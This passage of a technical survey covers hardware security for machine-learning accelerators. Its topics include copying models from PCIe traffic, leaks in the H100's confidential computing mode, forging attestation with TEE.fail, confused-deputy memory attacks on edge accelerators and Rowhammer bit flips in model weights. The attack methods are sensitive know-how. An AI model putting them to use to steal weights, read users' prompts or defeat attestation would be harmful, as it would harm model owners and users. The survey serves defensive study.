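To submit work, the driver writes a batch of commands into a buffer. It adds the buffer's address to a circular queue, moves the pointer that marks the end of the queue, and notifies the GPU by writing to a register called the doorbell. The GPU then fetches and executes the commands. The last command in each batch increments a semaphore, which the driver checks to see whether the work has finished.

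A launch command, like a command to AMD's laptop accelerator, is short because it mostly points to other data. The kernel code is already in the GPU's memory, so the host can launch the same kernel thousands of times without resending the code.

Thousands of threads run the same kernel, each on its own part of the data. Suppose a kernel computes a layer's output, a table of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers, and each block of 256 threads handles a tile of 128 by 128. The launch settings then specify 8 × 8 = 64 blocks, or 16,384 threads. Someone who could read these settings and knew the tile size could work out that the layer produces about a million numbers.

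Within a block, each group of 32 threads normally executes the same instruction at the same time on different numbers. When an "if" statement sends some threads one way and the rest another, the group usually runs the two routes in turn, leaving some threads idle during each. The running time of a kernel that branches this way can therefore depend on its data.

The 32 threads in a group execute each matrix instruction together. They hold pieces of two small tables in their registers, and a Tensor Core multiplies the tables. One common instruction multiplies a 16×16 table by a 16×8 table, which takes 2,048 multiplications. The H100 also has a larger instruction that four groups execute together, which can perform 262,144 multiplications.

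The compiler fixes the order of instructions within a thread, but hardware on the GPU chooses at run time which group of threads runs next, so one group can compute while another waits for memory. The exact interleaving therefore differs from run to run, unlike on Groq's chip. But the host usually launches the kernels in the same order, which closely follows the model's layers.

### Copying a model from PCIe traffic

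Some companies sell their models inside a finished product, such as a surveillance system, and charge a yearly licence fee. The customer has the machine but is not supposed to have the model. *Hermes Attack* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) considers a customer who wants to stop paying. It assumes that the seller has protected the host, for example with an encrypted disk and a trusted execution environment, and that nobody else uses the GPU. The customer could still connect a protocol analyser, an instrument that engineers use for debugging, to the PCIe link between the host and the GPU.

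Across the experiments, only 1% to 2% of the recorded data packets carried the copy and launch commands that the researchers needed. Most of the rest dealt with initialisation and synchronisation. For example, when a small digit classifier processed a single image on the oldest GPU in the study, the analyser captured 1,077,756 packets, of which about 20,000 (2%) were useful. Packets also often arrived out of order.

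The packets also contained no layer types, because the host had already translated the layers into kernels. But different types of layer use different kernels, and most developers take their kernels from Nvidia's standard libraries, so a convolution tends to use the same machine code in one company's model as in another's. The researchers ran models they already knew and catalogued which kernels each type of layer used.

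The attackers could then identify the layers of an unknown model. The model's kernel code crossed the link in copy commands, and each launch command contained the address of the code it started. The addresses of the inputs and outputs also showed which layers fed into which others. The attack on the Edge TPU could not recover all of these connections.

The weights crossed the link as plain numbers. The commands for some very large blocks of weights did not include the size, so the researchers calculated it from the layer's settings. For example, a convolution with 3×3 filters, 64 input channels and 128 output channels has 3 × 3 × 64 × 128 = 73,728 weights.

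Zhu and colleagues tested three models on three GPUs:

| Model | Layers | Learned parameters | Accuracy of original and copy | Time to rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier | 8 | 544,522 | 98.25% | 5 to 11 minutes |
| VGG16 image classifier | 60 | 15,001,418 | 93.59% | 11 to 17 minutes |
| ResNet-20 image classifier | 72 | 274,442 | 91.45% | 6 to 10 minutes |

Each copy had exactly the same accuracy as its original on 10,000 test images. The copies lacked only the dropout layers, which randomly discard some results during training and do nothing afterwards. The times include processing the recorded traffic but not building the catalogue, part of which the attacker must redo for a new type of GPU or new machine learning software.

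One image was enough, whereas the *BarraCUDA* attack needed millions of recordings, because the link carried the weights themselves.

The main practical limit was the analyser's memory, which held 4 GB in each direction. A larger version of VGG16 overflowed it, even though the model takes up only about 500 MB, because PCIe and the GPU add a lot of traffic. Zhu and colleagues pointed to a newer analyser with 64 GB, though a modern language model with hundreds of gigabytes of weights would overflow that too. They also suggested recording a large model in several parts, but did not try it.

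The researchers also considered defences. Decoy commands from a second program wouldn't help much, because each program has its own channel to the GPU and an attacker can tell the two sets of commands apart. Disguising the commands would only slow the attacker down. Running some layers on the host would hide those layers but make the model run much more slowly. Encrypting the link was the obvious answer, but ordinary GPUs at the time had no hardware to decrypt what the host sent.

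### Confidential computing on the H100

The H100 has this hardware, and Nvidia calls the mode that uses it confidential computing. The GPU can't protect a program on its own, so it works with a confidential virtual machine on the host. A virtual machine is a simulated computer, and a program called a hypervisor can run several of them on one real computer. The processor encrypts a confidential virtual machine's memory with a key that neither the hypervisor nor the administrator can obtain. Intel's version is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

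The design assumes an attacker who may control the host's operating system, hypervisor and firmware, and may read or change anything on the PCIe link. It doesn't try to stop this attacker from shutting the machine down. It also doesn't defend against sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the GPU's package to probe the memory inside, where code and data have to be unencrypted while the GPU uses them.

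Developers can use the mode without changing their programs. Studying it is much harder, because Nvidia has published few details and much of the software is closed. Gu and colleagues modified the open parts of the driver to record what passed between the software and the GPU, then compared the results with Nvidia's patents and talks. They identified four components that do most of the security work:

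| Component | Job |
|---|---|
| Foundation Security Processor | Starts early and checks Nvidia's signature on firmware for the GPU System Processor |
| GPU System Processor (GSP) | Manages the GPU and agrees on encryption keys with the driver |
| Secure Processor (SEC2) | Checks signed commands, decrypts data and erases memory |
| Copy engines | Move data into and out of the GPU, encrypting or decrypting it on the way |

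Once the firmware has passed its checks, the driver inside the virtual machine and the GSP negotiate a master secret. They derive 44 keys from it: six for the GSP, six for SEC2 and 32 for the eight copy engines. Each copy engine uses different keys for each direction of transfer, and keys for ordinary programs are separate from those for the operating system.

The GPU then closes off most of its memory as a protected region that the host can no longer read directly. Once a compute engine has used this region, the GPU blocks that engine from all memory outside it. A malicious kernel therefore can't simply copy secrets to memory the host can read.

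The host still has to get data into the protected region, and the GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory. They exchange data through a staging buffer, a piece of ordinary memory that both can access and that the administrator can read too:

- The driver encrypts the data in the virtual machine's private memory.
- It copies the encrypted data to the staging buffer.
- A copy engine fetches the data by DMA, checks that nobody has changed it and decrypts it into the protected region.

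Results return by the reverse route. Both sides also keep a counter that advances with every message, so the check fails if an attacker replays an old one.

When the driver sets up its memory management system, it first sends SEC2 some standard commands that contain no secrets. The driver signs these commands but doesn't encrypt them, so an attacker can read them but can't change them without SEC2 detecting it. These commands create 16 protected channels, which carry later commands in encrypted form. The GPU decrypts each encrypted command into the protected region before executing it.

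### What stayed exposed

Gu and colleagues examined six routes between the virtual machine and an H100. They found some information exposed on five and could not see enough of the sixth to judge it.

The most serious finding concerns the management calls that the driver sends to the GSP. Their contents are encrypted, but the headers and the queue's pointers are not, so an administrator can see when the driver makes a call and how many slots it fills. Gu and colleagues report that the administrator can often tell the type of a call that fills more than one slot.

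An attacker can also change the pointers that mark which call comes next. Suppose the GSP has carried out call 7 and the pointer marks call 8. Moving the pointer to 9 could make the GSP skip call 8, and moving it back to 7 could make it repeat call 7. The attacker could reorder, repeat or omit calls without being able to read or rewrite them. Gu and colleagues do not report testing this, so it is unclear whether another check in the GPU would catch it. They recommend encrypting the headers and pointers as well. The finding applies to management calls, not to the commands that launch kernels.

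The time a transfer through the GSP takes reveals something about its size. The researchers timed all 4,394 such transfers over the life of one virtual machine. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, because most of that time was spent on the call itself, but transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. An observer could therefore tell large transfers from small ones, though probably not 8 bytes from 256. Making every call take equally long would remove the difference, and adding random delays would make it harder to detect.

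To erase memory, the driver sends SEC2 signed commands to overwrite old data, but SEC2 can't encrypt anything, so its completion signals are unprotected. An attacker can watch the GPU erase memory and can tamper with these signals. If a false signal arrived early, the driver might treat memory as clean while it still held somebody's data, although Gu and colleagues did not demonstrate this. The signals and queue pointers on the channel that sets up memory management are also exposed. An attacker might redirect SEC2 to a false batch of commands there, but SEC2 should reject the batch because it lacks a valid signature.

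The fifth leak is minor. When a program makes an invalid memory access, the GPU encrypts the details but updates a pointer that the host can read. The update reveals that a fault occurred, but such faults are rare in a working program.

Gu and colleagues also tested the firewall around the GPU's control registers by reading the whole 16 MB register space 4 bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads. About 333,000 reads (7.94%) returned a nonzero value with protection off, compared with 1,042 with protection on. Some registers have to stay accessible so that the host can manage the GPU, but Nvidia hasn't documented what most of them contain. The 1,042 fields may be harmless, and the researchers ask Nvidia to explain them.

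None of these leaks revealed a weight, an input or a kernel, so the protected mode exposes much less than the unencrypted traffic that Zhu and colleagues recorded. Encryption still doesn't hide how much data crosses the link, so an observer could presumably estimate a model's total size as it loads.

### The route that carries the kernels

The sixth route is CUDA, which carries the model's weights, its kernels and the commands that launch them. Nvidia keeps this part of its software closed. Gu and colleagues saw CUDA collect keys for SEC2 and the copy engines, and they intercepted its calls to an encryption library, but they couldn't follow a launch from start to finish.

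They therefore reason from what the design requires. Weights and kernel code are large, so the copy engines probably decrypt them. Arguments and launch settings are small, so SEC2 may fetch and check them. The queues must either stay in the protected region or cross the link encrypted.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), who work for Confidential.ai, describe a different path in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They measured launch times on a newer GPU and attribute the extra time to an encrypted channel to the GSP, not to SEC2. The two accounts may describe different launch stages or hardware generations. A user's data could be safe either way, but outside researchers still can't say with confidence which processor checks the most important commands.

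The H100 analysis was also limited to a single GPU and two versions of Nvidia's driver, and the researchers couldn't inspect the firmware. They reported all their findings to Nvidia.

### What a GPU's attestation report covers

A customer who rents a protected GPU needs evidence that the protection is on, which the GPU provides through attestation. Nvidia burns a unique identity key into each chip during manufacture. When the GPU starts, it combines a secret in the chip with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, which it uses to sign its attestation reports.

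Verifier software inside the virtual machine first checks a chain of five certificates. The chain ends with Nvidia's root certificate, and the verifier uses its own copy of the root in case someone has tampered with the driver. It also queries an Nvidia service to check whether the company has revoked any of the others.

The verifier then requests the report, which contains 64 records, each with a hash of something the GPU has measured, such as a piece of firmware or its configuration. The report also identifies the driver and firmware versions. The verifier downloads Nvidia's expected values for those versions and compares them with the report. A single mismatch means the GPU isn't in the expected state. If everything matches, the user can allow the GPU to start work.

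The processor produces a separate report on the virtual machine. Together the two answer some of a customer's questions:

| Question | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|
| Is this a genuine Nvidia GPU? | The GPU's report |
| Does it have approved firmware and settings? | The GPU's report |
| What software did the virtual machine start with? | The virtual machine's report |
| Does this virtual machine use this GPU? | Neither report alone |
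| Where is the computer? | Neither report |
| Which kernels ran afterwards, and with which weights? | Neither report directly |

The GPU measures its firmware and configuration, but not the kernels that CUDA loads later. Two customers could therefore run different models on the same GPU and receive equally valid reports. The report would also stay the same if someone altered a kernel in the GPU's memory after the check, as researchers have done by disturbing neighbouring memory cells.

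A customer can still get indirect evidence about the kernels. If the virtual machine's report identifies its software exactly, and that software can load only one model, the customer can infer which model should be running. This inference requires trusting the software, the processor's report and Nvidia, which makes the GPU, signs its firmware and publishes the values that count as correct. An outside inspector can confirm that a GPU matches what Nvidia approved, but not that the approved firmware is free of mistakes.

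### TEE.fail: a real GPU report from another computer

In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik showed how much depends on the processor's report. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), a poster on that work, describes an attack on the host's memory. A GPU like the H100 has its memory inside its package, but a server processor keeps its data in modules plugged into the motherboard. For less than $1,000, the researchers built a device that sits between a module and the motherboard and records the traffic. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000.

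Everything they recorded was encrypted. But current server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same value at the same address always produces the same encrypted result. If an attacker knows that an address held 0 when its encrypted value was A7, and A7 appears there again, the attacker can tell without the key that the address holds 0 again.

Intel's earlier protection for personal computers did not have this weakness, but it covered only 512 MB of memory. To protect up to 1 TB on servers, Intel switched to a simpler method that also lacks the earlier checks against altered and replayed data.

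Intel's processors use protected software to vouch for the keys that sign attestation reports. This software looked up entries in a table, and secret numbers determined which ones. Chuang and colleagues matched encrypted values to work out which entries it had used, and from these they recovered its signing key. The key came from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully trusted and up to date, and they could use it to sign a report for any computer, including one with no protection.

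The researchers could bypass the GPU's protection without breaking it, because the GPU's report doesn't tie it to a particular virtual machine. The report shows only that a genuine, correctly configured GPU exists somewhere. Normally, the software inside the virtual machine provides this link by requesting the report from the GPU it is using, and customers trust that software because the processor's report identifies it. By forging the processor's report, the researchers could run any software they liked and present a genuine GPU report from another computer as their own.

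They demonstrated this on two applications built with dstack, a toolkit for running software in confidential virtual machines. One hosted programming notebooks, and the other was a front end for a language model. Both passed Nvidia's attestation while their work ran without protection, so a customer would have had no sign that the operator could read every prompt.

The attack also affects AMD processors. The researchers extracted signing keys from software inside a confidential virtual machine, even though the processor had AMD's newest defence, which hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor. That defence works against software, but a device on the memory bus can read the encrypted memory without going through the hypervisor.

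The attacker needs physical access to the machine and control of its operating system. A dishonest operator already has both, but a thief would struggle to get them in a well-guarded data centre. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an undated forum post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, puts the attack time at about 15 minutes.

Neither Intel nor AMD plans a fix. Intel's announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), published on the day of the disclosure, repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and rules out mitigations. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no update can change how its current processors encrypt memory.

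The manufacturers expect the data centre to keep attackers away from the hardware, but many customers choose confidential computing because they don't want to trust whoever runs the data centre. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that a remote customer can't use standard attestation to find out where a virtual machine is running, or whether someone is relaying its reports from another place.

Later remedies are meant to add this missing information. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects have begun to check whether a machine is in a known cloud, or to accept only specific processors that they know are in secure buildings. Intel has published a standard, Platform Ownership Endorsement, that lets an operator sign a statement that it controls a particular processor. Resetting the processor's attestation identity cancels old statements, which would help an operator recover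 after keys are stolen. The scheme is optional, and Intel had not released the tools for it when the forum post appeared. According to the post, Microsoft's Azure cloud already signed a similar statement, but Google's standard confidential virtual machines did not have one.

An endorsement would expose an attacker who forges reports in a basement. It would be much less useful to an inspector who suspects the operator, because the operator signs it. It also would not link a GPU's report to a virtual machine, so the customer would still rely on the virtual machine's software for that.

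### What Blackwell adds

Large models need several GPUs, which exchange intermediate results over NVLink. For this, the H100 offers Protected PCIe mode, which encrypts PCIe traffic but, for speed, leaves traffic between GPUs unencrypted. A reply in the Nvidia developer forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirms that a physical attack could expose the unencrypted traffic. It adds that suitable recording equipment may be hard to obtain because NVLink is Nvidia's own technology.

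Blackwell, the generation after the H100's, can also encrypt NVLink. Nvidia plans to let the GPU read a confidential virtual machine's private memory directly over an encrypted link, which would remove the staging buffer and the leaks that come from managing it. This requires support from the processor, the GPU and the operating system. Linux gained its first support in February 2026, but the system that Asad and Grunseid tested later that year still used staging buffers.

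Their benchmark compares protected and unprotected runs on one server with eight Blackwell B200 GPUs. It measures speed only and takes the security for granted. The extra time depends heavily on the software and the type of work:

| Work | Cost of protection |
|---|---|
| Language model on one GPU, standard software | 34% to 39% lower speed |
| Language model on one GPU, patched software | Usually under 1% |
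| Large mixture-of-experts model on four GPUs | 1.5% |
| The same model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| The same model on eight GPUs, short answers of 256 tokens | 14% |
| Training on eight GPUs with 16-bit numbers | 13% more time |

The first two rows come from different models, so they show the range but not the exact benefit of the patches. Most of the loss in the first row occurs because, in protected mode, the GPU has to wait while the software copies each new token back to the host. Normally the GPU starts on the next token during the copy. The patches move the copying to a separate thread so that the GPU can carry on. The loss for training with 8-bit numbers was 24%, which is more than the table shows.

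Arithmetic inside the GPU runs at almost full speed because the GPU encrypts data only when it leaves the chip. Loading a model is much slower. The host sent 51.6 GB per second to the GPU without protection and between 3.5 and 10 GB per second with it, depending on the test. A 100 GB model would therefore take 10 to 29 seconds to load instead of two, but this happens only once. Encrypted NVLink has 10% to 18% less bandwidth. Training slows down more than most inference because the GPUs exchange so much data.

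Each kernel launch also has a fixed cost. It takes 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it, a difference of about 12. This adds up when a model needs many launches for each token. Asad and Grunseid give an example with about 185 launches per step:

185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds.

The measured step grew from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds, close to this prediction. The launches take the same time whether the model serves one user or many, so they account for a smaller share of a busy server's time.

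CUDA can avoid most of this cost by recording a sequence of launches as a graph and then replaying the whole sequence with a single submission. The researchers tried this with a test program that imitates a language model and makes 181 launches per step:

| Method | Without protection | With protection |
|---|---|---|
| Separate launches | 2,644 microseconds | 6,358 microseconds |
| One recorded graph | 2,500 microseconds | 2,589 microseconds |

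In the first row, 181 launches at an extra 12 microseconds each should add about 2,200 microseconds, but protection added 3,714. The researchers don't explain the rest. They found a longer delay, about 31 microseconds per launch, when eight GPUs worked together.

Kernels can be recorded as a graph because a model repeats the same ones for every token. This regularity reduces the overhead of protection on a GPU, and some experimental accelerators use a fixed schedule to simplify memory protection too. A graph may also give an observer fewer submissions to time, since one encrypted submission replaces 181.

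Protected mode disables the tools that trace kernels and restricts precise timers on the GPU, because an attacker could use either to learn about protected data. An inspector therefore can't use those tools to record which kernels ran. The inspector is left with the activity of the host's software, the overall speed, and any records the program inside the virtual machine keeps of its own work.

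## Edge accelerators that act on addresses they cannot judge

An H100 has its own memory, and its protected mode keeps the host out of most of it. Accelerators in phones, cameras and other small devices usually share the host's memory, so their inputs and weights sit alongside every other program's data. A program may then be able to reach memory through the accelerator that it can't reach directly.

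This is an example of the confused deputy problem, in which a component with wide access carries out a request for someone who lacks that access. Suppose a printing service is allowed to read every file on a computer. If a user asks it to print a colleague's private letter, and it checks only whether the service itself can open the file, the user gets the letter. An accelerator has a similar weakness if its commands contain memory addresses and it has no record of which program each address belongs to.

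### One request with two different addresses

In a talk on accelerators in small devices, Danduri, in *Speed Kills*, follows a request through a chip made by NXP. A program wants to classify a picture with MobileNet, a small neural network. The picture has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers of one byte each, and the network returns 1,001 scores. The request goes through these steps:

- When the device starts, the driver builds a page table for the accelerator. This table translates the addresses in commands into locations in physical memory.
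- The program asks the driver to add its input and output buffers to the table.
- The program writes its commands in a reserved area of memory that it shares with the accelerator. They include the addresses of the picture and of the space for the scores.
- The program submits the commands through the driver.
- The accelerator looks up the addresses, reads the picture, runs the network and writes the scores.

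Suppose the picture is at addresses 100,000 to 250,527. A messaging app that also uses the accelerator has a private photo in its buffer at 400,000 to 550,527. If the first program gives 400,000 as its input address, the accelerator finds a valid entry in the table and classifies the private photo. The program then receives scores for a photo it was not allowed to read. If the program gave 400,000 as its output address instead, the accelerator would overwrite part of the photo.

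The processor would have blocked the program from reading the photo itself, because each program on the host has its own page table. Danduri explains that the accelerator has one table for all programs and can't tell which program sent a command. A check could still stop the request at several points:

| Point in the request | Possible check | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| The program writes its commands | The program's own software checks the addresses | An attacker who controls the program can remove the check |
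| The driver adds buffers to the table | Do these buffers belong to the program? | The program can still use entries that other programs added |
| The driver receives the commands | Does every address lie in the program's own buffers? | The driver has to understand the command format |
| The accelerator looks up an address | Is the address in a table for this program only? | The hardware needs separate tables and must know which to use |
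| The accelerator is about to read or write | Does the host confirm that this command may use this memory? | The accelerator has to wait for an answer |

According to Danduri, vendors left out such checks to make the accelerators faster. They let the program, the operating system kernel and the accelerator share memory, so most communication could bypass the operating system. They also mapped entire regions of memory in advance instead of one buffer at a time. A program can then give the accelerator addresses in memory that nobody meant it to use. Protecting the operating system's own memory would limit the damage, but programs could still reach each other's data.

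The attacker doesn't always have to persuade someone to install a malicious app. Danduri says that in the talk's demonstration, a flaw that let an attacker corrupt four bytes of a legitimate program's memory was enough for the attack.

### Six vulnerable designs out of seven

*Speed Kills* (Danduri and Machiry, 2026), a later paper with almost the same title, is the first in-depth study of these attacks. Their tool, DeputyHunt, uses a language model to help work out how an accelerator handles addresses. It analyzes the software's code and observes the software as it runs. They examined seven accelerators, from Google, Nvidia, Hailo, Texas Instruments, NXP, AWS and Rockchip, and found the attack feasible on six.

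The six designs affect more than 128 chip models and over 100 million devices. These numbers measure exposure and don't mean that anyone has attacked the devices. The vendors acknowledged the work, and the vulnerability is publicly listed as CVE-2025-66425. Their acknowledgement doesn't mean they have fixed it, and a fix that needs new hardware couldn't reach devices already in use.

One design in the study resisted the attack, so accelerators can share memory without this weakness. AMD's laptop accelerator, which was not in the study, avoids it by confining each program to its own buffers.

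Danduri and Machiry propose a defence called on-demand validation, and estimate from simulation that it adds about 15% to the running time. It probably develops an idea from Danduri's talk, that the accelerator checks with the host whether a command is allowed to use a region of memory before reading or writing there.

The cost varies greatly between programs. A benchmark website lists these results from Danduri and Machiry:

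| Program | Extra running time |
|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | 0.56% |
| Three tests based on LeNet | 1.34% to 6.13% |
| Fourier transform, used in signal processing | 15.71% |
| Graph search | 20.91% |
| MobileNetV2 image classifier | 47.46% |

Matrix multiplication probably does well because it performs a lot of arithmetic on each block of data, so the accelerator rarely needs a check for a new block. Graph search jumps between addresses and would need more checks. The MobileNetV2 result matters most for small devices, since classifying images is a large part of their work. If each picture took 47% longer, a camera that could classify 30 pictures a second would classify only about 20. The 15% figure may therefore be too optimistic for some of the devices that need the defence.

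### Checking addresses in the driver

Danduri also proposes having the driver inspect every command before the accelerator receives it. The driver could do this because it can identify the program making the request and the buffers that program owns. This approach wouldn't need new hardware, but the driver would have to find every address in the commands, and vendors often keep the software that builds those commands closed. Danduri suggests that vendors might have to publish it.

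The driver must also make sure that the commands don't change after it has checked them. Azad (2020) studied the driver for Samsung's accelerator. On that system, an app builds its model directly in a buffer that it shares with the operating system kernel and the accelerator. If the app can still write to the buffer, it could replace an address after the driver has approved it. The driver could prevent this by copying the commands to private memory before checking them, but designers use shared buffers to avoid copying.

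More checks also mean more code in the driver, which runs with the operating system's full privileges. GitHub's *Fall of the machines* describes an attack on Qualcomm's driver, which mainly passes messages to the accelerator and allocates shared memory. The documentation was so sparse that the researcher had to work out much of the driver's behaviour by trial and error. On the test phone, even Qualcomm's own neural network service didn't seem to use the accelerator, but an attacker could still exploit its driver.

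### Checking addresses inside the accelerator

In *sNPU* (2024), Feng, Feng and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Tsinghua University add the checks to the accelerator and assume that its driver may be malicious. They started from TrustZone, a trusted execution environment in many phones that divides the hardware and software into a normal world and a secure world, which might hold the owner's face data.

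Phone makers already use TrustZone with accelerators, but they typically switch the whole accelerator between the secure and normal worlds. This requires moving its driver into the secure world and clearing sensitive data at every switch. It also prevents a secure task from running alongside an ordinary one. Feng and colleagues found that most models use less than half the arithmetic capacity of a TPU core, so running several at once could save a lot of hardware.

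The first component, the Guarder, sits just before the accelerator's DMA engine. Its translation registers convert the addresses in a request to physical addresses, and its checking registers list the regions a task may use. A few registers are enough because a neural network layer works on large contiguous blocks of inputs, weights and outputs.

Suppose a translation register maps addresses 0–16,383 to physical addresses 5,000,000–5,016,383, and an ordinary task requests 1,280 bytes starting at address 2,000. The Guarder converts this range to 5,002,000–5,003,279, then finds a checking register that lets ordinary tasks read addresses 4,000,000–5,999,999, so the request goes ahead. If the converted address were in the secure region, the Guarder would reject the request before the DMA engine fetched anything.

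An IOMMU would check the same request many more times. The DMA engine splits the request into packets of 64 bytes, and the IOMMU looks up the address of each one:

1,280 ÷ 64 = 20 lookups.

Across the models that Feng and colleagues tested, the Guarder made about 5% as many translation requests as an IOMMU.

The IOMMU keeps recent translations in a small cache. If the translation it needs isn't there, it must search the page tables in memory, which can stall the accelerator. The IOMMU reduced speed by nearly 20% when its cache held only four translations, and still by nearly 10% when it held 32. The Guarder caused no such loss. These figures come from a detailed simulation of one accelerator running six models, and they exclude the time needed to prepare a task and decrypt its model.

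### Data left in the scratchpad

Checking main memory addresses doesn't protect data that is already inside the accelerator. Software refers to scratchpad data by its position in the scratchpad, so these accesses never pass through an IOMMU. Encrypting main memory doesn't help either, because the accelerator decrypts the data while loading it.

Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) demonstrated this problem on GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm, where a kernel could read data that an earlier kernel had left in the chip's local memory. In a demonstration, an attacker used the leftover data to follow another user's conversation with a language model.

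Developers can make each kernel clear its local memory before it finishes. But Trail of Bits warns that the compiler may delete the instructions that do this, because nothing later in the kernel uses the cleared memory. Developers may not notice, since GPU programs are rarely stored in their final form and few tools can analyse them.

Clearing the scratchpad between tasks also takes time if a task must resume later, because the accelerator has to save and restore its data. Feng and colleagues measured a slowdown of about 25% when the accelerator did this after every tile. Doing it less often reduces the slowdown but makes urgent tasks wait. Dividing the scratchpad permanently between the two worlds avoids the clearing, but some models run much more slowly with less space.

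sNPU instead adds one bit to each line of the scratchpad, 1 for secure and 0 for normal. Each core has a matching bit that only secure software can set. In a core's private scratchpad, a task can read a line only if the bits match. It can overwrite any line, and the line then takes the core's bit. For example, suppose a secure task leaves the number 7 in a line and an ordinary task then runs on the same core. The ordinary task can't read the 7. If it writes a 3 there, it can read the 3, but the 7 is gone.

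Several cores may use a shared scratchpad at the same time, so an ordinary task there can neither read nor overwrite a secure line. Overwriting one could ruin a computation that was still running. Each line holds at least 128 bits of data, so the extra bit adds less than 1% to the memory.

The cores also send each other intermediate results over an on-chip network. A malicious scheduler could place its own task on the core that is due to receive a secret result. In sNPU, each transfer therefore begins with the sender's security bit, and an ordinary core can't accept data from a secure one. The check takes no extra clock cycles. Models ran in nearly 20% less time with sNPU's network than when cores sent results through protected main memory.

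### A small program that sets the rules

In sNPU, the Monitor, a small program in the secure world, fills in the registers and security bits. Before a secure task starts, the Monitor allocates the task's memory, hashes the task's code and compares the hash with the value the user expects. Unlike the H100's attestation report, this check covers the accelerator's program, at least when the program loads.

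Before loading a task, the Monitor also checks that the cores the driver has assigned match the layout the task expects. If the driver gave a row of four cores to a task that expects a 2×2 square, the task could exchange data with two cores it was never meant to use.

The Monitor has 12,854 lines of code, of which 10,781 are for cryptography and 1,564 allocate memory. The driver for Nvidia's NVDLA accelerator has 631,063 lines. Users of sNPU don't have to trust such a driver to keep a secure task's data secret, though they do have to trust the Monitor, the other software in the secure world and the hardware. Feng and colleagues exclude physical attacks and side channels from their threat model, so their design wouldn't stop someone from recovering a model's layers with a probe.

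The hardware also separates only two worlds. The photo app and the messaging app in the earlier example would normally both be in the normal world, where the Monitor makes no checks. sNPU would protect the owner's face data in secure memory from a malicious request, but it probably wouldn't protect the messaging app's photo unless the driver separated the two apps. Feng and colleagues say that more security bits would allow more worlds but would require more hardware. The Monitor can also separate secure tasks from each other, though this adds some delay.

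The four methods therefore offer different protection:

| Method | Can it separate two ordinary apps? | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| IOMMU | Yes, if each app has its own table | Nearly 10% to nearly 20% lower speed |
| Driver checks | Yes, if the driver finds every address and nobody can change it afterwards | No measurement |
| On-demand validation | Yes, if the host knows which app sent the command | About 15% more time, but 47% for MobileNetV2 |
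| sNPU's Guarder | Not by itself; it separates secure memory from normal memory | No measurable loss of speed |

The overheads come from simulations of different accelerators, so they are only a rough guide to which method is faster. An IOMMU with a table for each app is the most established way to stop the request for the messaging app's photo. But the driver must still fill in those tables correctly, and an attacker who corrupts a GPU's own memory may be able to bypass the IOMMU by exploiting driver bugs.

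## Rowhammer on GPUs: changing the program in memory

The address checks described in the last section stop an accelerator from carrying out forbidden requests. Rowhammer bypasses these checks because the attacker's program accesses only its own memory, which they allow. Enough of these accesses in quick succession can change bits in nearby memory.

Memory chips store each bit as a small electrical charge in a cell, and the cells sit in tightly packed rows. Reading anything in a row activates the whole row, which makes a little charge leak from the rows beside it. The chip refreshes every row many times a second, so the leak normally does no harm. But if a program activates one row often enough between refreshes, a bit in a neighbouring row can flip from 0 to 1 or 1 to 0. Many chips have a defence that detects heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours early, but attackers have found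 ways to evade it.

Researchers have studied Rowhammer on ordinary processors for more than a decade, and on Nvidia's GPUs since 2025. The damage depends on what the flipped bit belongs to:

| Target | What it contains | What a change can do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers a model learned in training | Spoil one model's answers |
| Page tables | The map from a program's addresses to physical memory | Let a program read and write other programs' data |
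| Kernel code | The instructions the GPU executes | Spoil the answers of every model that uses the kernel |

### One flipped bit in a weight

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reported the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card. The researchers tested four memory banks on each of three GPUs, for about 30 hours per bank. They found eight bit flips on an RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory, and none on a laptop RTX 3080 or on an A100, a data centre GPU with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Flipping a bit in the A6000's weakest row took about 12,300 activations of a neighbouring row within one 23-millisecond refresh period.

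Eight flips in four banks is very few, but one can be enough to ruin a model. Many models store weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers, which consist of a sign, a five-bit exponent and a fraction. The size of a typical weight is:

size = (1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 15)

A weight of 0.02 is 1.28 × 2⁻⁶, so its stored exponent is 9, or 01001 in binary. If the first of those five bits flips, the exponent becomes 11001, or 25, and the weight becomes 1.28 × 2¹⁰, or about 1,311. The weight is then 65,536 times too large, and its products far outweigh the other terms the layer adds up. A flip in the fraction has a much smaller effect. One such flip in the study would change 0.02 to about 0.021.

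Lin and colleagues tested four bit flips on five image classifiers. Two of the flips were in the first bit of an exponent and reduced accuracy from 57–80% to about 0.1%, which is no better than guessing among the classifiers' 1,000 categories. The other two were in the fraction and made almost no difference.

Earlier attackers needed full knowledge of a model to choose the 10 to 20 bits that would do the most damage. Here the researchers hit a different random weight in each attempt, and after eight attempts accuracy had fallen by more than 99% on average.

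The attacker has to share the GPU with the victim, and the GPU's error correction has to be off. None of the eight flips was in the right position to do the same damage to models with 32-bit weights. A model's owner could also detect the change by rehashing the weights and comparing the result with the original hash.

### Page tables and the rest of the GPU's memory

Some of the small accelerators in the last section used one page table for all programs. An Nvidia GPU gives each program its own page table, but it stores them in GPU memory, where Rowhammer can alter them.

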